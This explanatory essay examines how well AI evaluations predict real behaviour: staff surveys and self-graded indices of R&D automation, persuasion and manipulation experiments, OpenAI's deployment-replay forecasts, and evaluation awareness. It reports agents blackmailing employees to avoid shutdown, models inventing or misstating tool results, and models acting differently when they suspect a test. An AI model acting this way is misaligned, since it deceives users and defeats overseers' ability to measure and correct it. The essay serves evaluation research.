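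Speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten, a tenfold increase in speed. But if the chart is of little use and the researcher would never have made it by hand, it adds little value. METR considers value more relevant to the pace of AI research, though harder for people to estimate.

Respondents also gave noticeably inconsistent answers to two questions whose answers METR expected to be roughly inverses of each other. One asked how long last month's work would have taken without AI, and the other asked what fraction of its value they would have produced without AI.

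METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group it examined. METR's tentative explanation is that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial. But they may have lowered them too far, or have done work that AI helps with less. METR also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

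The sample adds to the uncertainty because METR recruited mainly from the programming site GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which suggests that respondents mean what they say. METR treats this as weak evidence because the answers varied widely, a language model estimated the salaries, and most of the value of an employee's extra work goes to the employer, so what employees would pay is a poor guide to that value.

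### How laboratories rate their own progress

AI companies use similar ratings to judge how much their models speed up the development of the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show this and that direct evidence must come from inside the companies. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, reported by gentic.news, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview. This is an estimate of output, so METR's distinction between speed and value applies. No trial has measured the same staff's output without AI.

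In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of staff surveys. It recommended a larger sample, a different framing and more detailed response options. METR says that, on the evidence in the original report alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6.

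Anthropic's argument also depended on a threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. If survey respondents were asked only whether a model could replace a researcher, their answers would not show that researchers had become several times as productive.

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure that doesn't depend on its employees' impressions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a way for the public to follow how much AI contributes to building its successors. The measure rates tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3 AI does large chunks of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most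 of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The ratings of Claude's contribution came from Claude itself. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including Slack messages, from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude grader assigned the ratings.

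A separate grader prevents one copy of the model from approving its own reasoning, but both copies may make the same mistakes. For example, both might credit Claude with a decision that an employee made in an unrecorded conversation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. Comparing the ratings with those of people who know the work would test for such errors. Ariel and Laban used outside raters to check their graders.

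The choice of tasks may also raise the figure. By July 2026 staff were already giving Claude much of their work, so the list may include jobs that nobody would have done without Claude, such as the researcher's chart.

Even if every rating is right, the index doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Suppose the 26% were a share of working hours, and Claude did all that work instantly while helping with nothing else. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or lower, because people spend time supervising it.

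The jump from under 1% to 26% is also partly due to the threshold. Suppose tasks are spread along a bell curve from least to most automated, and the whole curve moves towards more automation by the same amount every six months. If the share above AL4 was 1% at the start and 26% after six months, it would be about 85% after a year. The share would appear to rise suddenly and then slow down as it approached 100%, even though the underlying change was steady. Real progress may not be steady, but we can't tell from this share whether it is.

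CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the available evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Anthropic has let METR examine much more than it publishes. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

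METR could state its main conclusions freely, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to combine it.

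## Does attitude change in an experiment predict behaviour?

In most tests of AI persuasion, researchers pay members of an online panel to rate their own agreement with a statement, read a message or chat with a model, and then rate their agreement again. A control group reads or chats about something unrelated. The effect of the AI is the difference between the two groups' agreement at the end, usually in points on a 0–100 scale.

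*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

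Outside an experiment, a shift in agreement leads to harm only if people choose to have the conversation, keep their new opinion until they can act on it (even if they hear the other side in the meantime), and then act.

Suppose a campaign invites a million people to chat with its model about a referendum, and 2% accept. If the conversation changes the minds of 10% of those 20,000 people, the campaign gains 2,000 supporters. If 15% of those supporters keep their new opinion until polling day, 300 remain, and if half of them vote, the campaign gains 150 votes. A standard persuasion experiment estimates the share of participants who change their minds, but not how many people would accept the invitation, keep their new opinion or vote.

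### Judging a message and being persuaded by it

Some evaluations don't even measure attitude change. In the email trial, three raters scored how persuasive each email was, but nobody checked whether the emails changed readers' minds.

Some evidence supports using people's ratings of how effective a message is. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between these ratings and people's attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. But a positive correlation across readers doesn't show that ratings can identify the better of two messages. In this invented example, different people read two emails about a museum, rate them out of 10 and then score their interest in visiting out of 100.

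| | Rating of email A | Rating of email B | Interest after email A | Interest after email B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum lovers | 9 | 8 | 70 | 80 |
| Everyone else | 5 | 4 | 30 | 40 |

With equal numbers of readers in each group, the correlation between rating and interest is 0.88, because museum lovers give higher numbers for everything. Yet email B creates more interest even though email A gets higher ratings. To find out whether ratings can be used to pick the better message, researchers have to compare average ratings with average effects across many messages. The same applies to evaluators who use ratings to decide which of two models is more persuasive.

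Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of evidence in *This House Debates AI*. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters, and five raters judged each debate without knowing the debaters' identities. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. It scored higher than the human debaters for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for convincingness and evidence.

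The raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they had declared the winner. They may have recognised the more persuasive case, or they may have given the win to whichever side they had come to agree with. One advantage of the debates over most persuasion experiments is that the raters heard both sides.

### AI against expert persuaders

A later set of experiments measured attitude change directly and found a much clearer advantage for AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the persuaders tried to convince. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, exchanged messages with a person or a model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of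 14 minutes.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, 43 of them returned for a second experiment. The table shows how far each group moved participants' agreement compared with a control conversation.

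| Persuader | Average shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Models limited to human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. This might also explain why Llama only matched experienced debaters in formal debates, although the model, the format and the measure all differed too.

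Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded participants about as well as accurate ones. Whether participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

That explanation also limits what the experiments can predict. If the advantage depends on volume, it also depends on people reading the replies. Participants earned about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to read six replies of 300 words each. The same people might close the window after the first reply if a campaign sent them.

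In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again a median of ten months after their conversations. Previous follow-ups of this kind, including the one in the 2025 experiments, had stopped at one or two months. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

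The AI's remaining effect suggests that at least some participants had changed their minds and weren't just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But an evaluator who used the first result to predict the effect ten months later would have overestimated it almost sevenfold.

### Donations from a study bonus

The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

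The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is right, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 11. The ratio also compares amounts of money rather than numbers of people. The share of participants who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and much of the AI's lead came from larger gifts.

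The donation used real money but was still a proxy for ordinary giving. Participants could give up to £1 of a bonus they had just received from the study, so they didn't have to take out a bank card or give up money they had planned to spend. When the same company raised money for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, it collected £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. The canvassers also had to type and could not paste in prepared text, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

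The donation is an even weaker proxy for fraud. Participants had little reason to distrust a well-known charity, whereas a fraudster has to overcome suspicion and the victim can lose their savings. The AI did influence a small, immediate payment, but when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

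In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants a reason to resist persuasion by paying them for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. A person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, tried to steer them towards an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

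Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, participants chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. Some would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, so the 45.7% figure overstates how often Claude misled them, but the ten-point gap between Claude and people paid to deceive is still informative. The experiment measured decisions that cost participants money, although the amounts were small and few people care deeply about a trivia question.

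Claude's influence also faded during the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues think people complied less once they had found the AI unreliable. A test with a single question would not have shown this decline. But the effects of real deception may last longer, because victims often don't learn that they were misled until much later.

### When attitudes and actions diverge

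Evaluators often measure attitudes because actions are harder to observe. This is reasonable if the most effective ways of changing attitudes are also the most effective ways of changing behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) examined 317 studies that compared versions of a message and found that the versions' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

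That finding is about which kind of message works better, so it doesn't show how many people will act. Someone can sincerely intend to sign a petition and then give up when the website requires an email address.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether attitude change predicts behaviour when AI does the persuading, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. AI models talked to British adults about one of several real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and submit the form. The two experiments involved 14,779 people.

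The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes the most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

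These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.05, based on only 15 combinations, is about −0.47 to 0.55. For the correlation of 0.18, based on eight strategies, it is −0.60 to 0.79. Errors in estimating each effect also pull the correlations towards zero. The study therefore can't rule out a moderate relationship, and it doesn't overturn O'Keefe's much broader comparison.

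The results for individual strategies are stronger evidence. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it raised the signing rate the least, by 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. An evaluator who chose the factual strategy because it did well on attitudes would have underestimated the largest effect on signing by nearly a third. This would be a failure of elicitation, because the evaluator would have chosen the prompt for its effect on attitudes instead of its effect on signing.

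Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. An existing supporter's rating can't rise much on an agreement scale, but they may never have signed anything. If a model persuades that person to sign, a test of attitudes will show almost no effect. The same could be true of someone who already sympathises with a violent cause and needs only encouragement to act.

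*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies that measured beliefs and actions separately in 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, with one group and not to deceive the other. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model.

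After stating their final view, participants could take two actions. One required no money, such as signing a petition or asking to consult an adviser. The other meant giving up or risking part of their bonus. The table shows where Akbulut and colleagues found a significantly larger effect with the AI than with the cards.

| Subject | Changed sides | Took the action without money | Committed money |
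|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Investment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Health supplements | Only when told to manipulate | No | No |

A change in belief therefore did not reliably predict which actions would follow. Participants in India were less likely than the others to strengthen their beliefs about policy and health but more likely to take both kinds of action, so a test of beliefs alone would have ranked the countries differently from a test of behaviour.

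Some of the variation may come from the tasks. The cards were unusually effective on health, which left the AI less room to do better. Asking for a financial adviser is also an odd sign of harm, since a good adviser might talk someone out of a bad investment. The funds, supplements and campaigning organisations were invented, and the researchers prevented participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. A real customer could search for a supplement's name and find no record of it.

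How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict its success either. In the policy conversations, it used them in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers told it to and 8.8% when they didn't, yet participants in the two conditions were about equally likely to change their beliefs or act. An evaluator who graded only the transcripts would have expected the model to be far more dangerous when told to manipulate. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, perhaps because participants noticed them, or because the model resorted to them when its other arguments were failing.

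### Do experiments overstate or understate the effect?

Experiments may overstate AI's influence, mainly because participants are paid to engage. DeepMind's participants had to exchange at least five rounds of messages with the model. Outside a study, most people who receive a political message don't reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem in both of their 2026 papers, and suggest in the petition study that getting people to engage may be harder than finding the right argument.

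Participants also usually received AI messages arguing for only one side. In an election, the other side would send messages too, perhaps using an equally capable model, and the two effects might largely cancel out. People may also learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as coming from AI, although studies so far have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

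On the other hand, the experiments may understate AI's influence because the contact is brief. Participants talk to an unfamiliar chatbot for about ten minutes, while many people use the same chatbot every week and may come to trust it. Text messages from friends can be unusually effective, and a familiar chatbot might gain some of that advantage. Tailoring arguments with personal data, however, added little in the 2025 experiments.

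People who want to manipulate others could also train a model for persuasion, which was very effective in the 2025 experiments, or approach only people who already sympathise with them. As with uplift, an average can hide the few people who matter most, in this case those who are easiest to influence.

Which error matters more depends on the behaviour being predicted. For mass political persuasion, the experiments probably overstate the effect of offering people a conversation, because few will accept and most of the attitude change fades within months. The effect of a conversation the day before a vote has less time to fade, but the ten-month follow-up doesn't measure how much remains after a day.

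Fraud depends much less on lasting attitude change, because the victim has to believe the fraudster only until the payment goes through. Anyone who has answered several messages has already chosen to engage, so paying participants for their attention distorts the results less for this group. The main uncertainty is whether an effect on a £1 bonus extends to large sums of the victim's own money.

None of these experiments followed people through months of repeated contact, so they are least informative about someone who confides in the same chatbot every day for a year. That person might become more dependent on its advice, or might learn to distrust it, as Liu and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

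## Do pre-release tests predict the behaviour of deployed models?

Persuasion experiments and uplift trials measure what people do after using a model. Developers also have to predict how often the model itself will misbehave after release, for example by lying about its work, encouraging a user's delusions or going beyond its instructions. Tests of the model's own behaviour need no human participants, but the model may still behave differently in real use.

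Evaluators often pick prompts because they are likely to cause failures, so the results are weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary conversations. Evaluators may also ask a model what it would do instead of letting it act, or leave out the tools and files it would have when deployed. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

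### Saying and doing

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that briefly describe a situation and ask the model to judge an action or choose one. In one example from the TrustLLM benchmark, the model plays a babysitter and chooses between exposing a child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. A correct answer shows that the model can tell which option people approve of.

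Evaluators must assume, when they predict behaviour from such answers, that the answers carry over to other situations and to agents built on the same model. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that feeds it information and turns its output into actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the assumption about agents, which they think researchers have neglected, and argue that agents differ from bare models in four ways.

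An agent's inputs are much messier than a questionnaire's. In their invented example, a questionnaire states that a model's developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. A working agent would learn about the replacement from a colleague's email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody would mention copying. The agent's outputs are also less restricted, because it can combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. It sees the result of each step and adapts over a long task. The scaffold changes how the model processes information, by giving it a memory and prompting it to plan.

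Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out when acting as agents. In another study they cite, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They also cite a test in which agents blackmailed a company's employees to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of cases. The scenario was artificial, so the test shows that agents can behave this way but not how often they would in real use.

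The authors call their argument and evidence preliminary. Some of the evidence shows only that scaffolds make models more capable, not that they make them less safe. Questionnaires could still be useful for screening if models that gave better answers also behaved better as agents. To find out, researchers would have to test many models both ways and compare the rankings. Even then, customers can connect a model to scaffolds that its developer has never seen.

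### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced a method that uses real prompts instead of invented ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
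2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grading model checks each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

They tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at how it had behaved in use, but the forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

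The table gives four of the results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
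| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was very accurate and would have warned OpenAI of a threefold rise. The simulation also predicted that hateful content would increase, but by only about a third as much as it did. It predicted that fabricated facts would become less common, but they became more common. It predicted a steep fall in calculator hacking, but the rate tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

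### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

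| Change in the real rate | Simulation correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation did better than the difficult prompts only on the larger changes, and a developer can't know before release which changes will be large. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors on those changes were about extremism. No model had failed on the difficult prompts in that category, so they predicted no change. This is a weakness of using a small set of prompts, but one category therefore accounts for much of the gap between the two methods.

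On a logarithmic scale, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 replies, so any forecast that separates the common kinds from the rare ones will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures show that its real rates had a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 with the previous model's rates.

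A developer could also use those previous rates as a forecast, assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the one before it. The simulation was closer than this forecast to GPT-5.4's real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed by at least 1.5 times. A developer who assumes no change cannot foresee a new problem, so the simulation may still be worth running.

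Williams and colleagues registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts in the paper are blind, but the team completed them after the release. The original forecasts did not predict the outcomes significantly better than the previous model's rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

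After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its data that had both favoured the simulation. With these corrected, the simulation beat the difficult prompts by a margin that just reached significance (p = 0.047). The team says this result shouldn't count as confirmatory.

### Why some forecasts failed

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay and real use. If the replay had reproduced those conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

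They suspect the main fault was that the simulation generated replies through different software from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed. Later forecasts will show whether the fix was enough. OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warned that the estimates sometimes had "significant biases".

Agents are harder to replay because they edit files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past responses. They tested this on OpenAI staff's work with Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave a judging model one real and one simulated session and asked it to pick the real one.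 It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% once the simulator had all of these aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That result shows that the simulation looks realistic to a model, but it doesn't show that its forecasts are accurate. OpenAI used such a replay to estimate that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in coding work, mostly in minor ways. It called this a signal about internal use rather than a direct measure of safety for customers, who may set different tasks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also cites a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks as part of its evidence on alignment.

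### What the comparison can't detect

The same grading model scored the simulated replies and the real ones, so its mistakes can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose that in every 100,000 replies the grader wrongly flags 100 harmless ones, and true misbehaviour rises from 10 cases to 40. A simulation that missed the rise would forecast 110 flagged replies, and the grader would flag 140 in real use. The forecast would seem too low by a factor of only 1.3, even though true misbehaviour was four times as high as the simulation found.

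OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier system cards, but that validation may not hold for new models. For example, the graders use a model's written reasoning to detect deception. If a new model's deception no longer showed in that reasoning, the graders would miss it both before and after release.

Simulations can also miss rare harms. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing even one case. Researchers could oversample riskier conversations and adjust the results to account for this, but old conversations may never trigger a danger that comes from a new tool.

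The researchers found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but they could expect to detect only kinds that occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000. A kind slightly rarer than that would still occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies. The audit would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This is encouraging, but it is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

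OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that the model goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 does, though "absolute rates remain low". Even a low rate can mean many cases when a model does a huge number of tasks.

The ChatGPT sample also left out temporary chats, which someone planning a crime might well prefer. It excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, outside software that connects to the models, and people who had opted out of sharing their data.

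OpenAI invented the method, ran it, graded the results and owns the data. No outside group appears to have replicated it, and none could do so fully without access to private conversations. *SIM-UT* (2026) used a related method to test medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India on simulated patients based on real conversations. It warns that real conversations are longer and more varied than the simulated ones, so developers still need to monitor the chatbots in use.

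### Forecasts from public conversations

Two of the OpenAI researchers also tested whether outsiders could use public data to predict how deployed models behave. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people had agreed to share in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with private records of real use.

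For three of the models, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of individual forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so if the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000, the real rate could easily be 1 or 100.

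Forecasts from WildChat were also a rough guide to which model was safer. For each kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues ranked the models by forecast rate and by real rate, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. When they compared two models, the forecasts were right about which was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as inventing tool results. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The real rates for these six kinds also came from ChatGPT, where people use agents much less than in Codex, so the forecasts might be even worse for a coding agent.

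Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. Their ranking almost matched the one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages invented high-stakes conversations, for the 11 models that both tests covered (rank correlation 0.97). They suggest that everyday failures may reflect a general tendency that also leads to severe ones. But they think Petri's average score may mostly reflect everyday failures, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about severe harm. The rankings may also match simply because newer models do better on both tests.

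They admit that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have been "marking its own homework" when it graded other OpenAI models. Replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but that wouldn't remove a bias the two judges shared. The ranking also agreed with Petri's, but both came from tests rather than from behaviour in real use.

### Can models tell that they are being tested?

Models are good at recognising tests when asked to. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked how test-like each one was. Given a random record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the weakest models and 50% for guessing.

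OpenAI's replays look much more like real use than traditional tests do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own records, and it labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

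A replayed conversation still contains an older model's replies, which might affect whether it seems real to the new model. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a conversation influenced how test-like it seemed to other models, even with its last nine messages regenerated. Conversations by Claude models seemed the most real to every judge. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model being tested, as OpenAI did. Their study is the closest to an outside check on replaying conversations, but it didn't test forecasts of misbehaviour.

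Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in OpenAI's alignment tests, depending on the test, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

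### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in settings that look like tests minus its rate in ordinary use:

ED = P(test) − P(use)

Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of real cases. Suppose also that ED, the test rate minus the real rate, is −20 percentage points. The real rate is then 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the claim is false even though the model passed the test. Running the same test more times wouldn't reveal this gap. To find it, evaluators have to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

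If a model behaves differently in tests than in deployment, a test that catches it doing something harmful still proves that it is capable of it. But an estimate of how often the model does so becomes less certain, and a claim that the rate is below some limit may be wrong. The problem most affects tests for behaviour that a model could suppress, such as deception.

There is some direct evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, removing a model's reasoning about being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, and adding such reasoning made it less common. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a later study in which the same kind of change had at most small effects on models with publicly available weights. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*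 (2026) also found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently in it.

*SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, some of which involved a single chat reply and others control of a simulated robot. In cases where the researchers could read the models' reasoning, the models suspected a test in 19% of the chats and 6% of the robot tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of the others.

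Suspicion may not have caused that difference, since a blatantly dangerous instruction could prompt both suspicion and refusal. Even if suspicion did cause it, the effect on the overall result could be small. If the model suspected a test in a fifth of cases, the measured unsafe rate would be 36% (0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 39), compared with 39% if it never suspected one. In one robot task, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test where it ought to refuse, but followed the instruction anyway.

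These studies don't give evaluators a standard way to correct a test result. Some evaluators already consider the problem serious enough to withhold a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### Attempts to reduce evaluation awareness

A 2026 survey, *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, describes three remedies: making tests more like real use, keeping information about tests out of training, and suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. It argues that without them, conclusions from evaluations aren't valid. That claim seems too strong for tests in which the model misbehaves.

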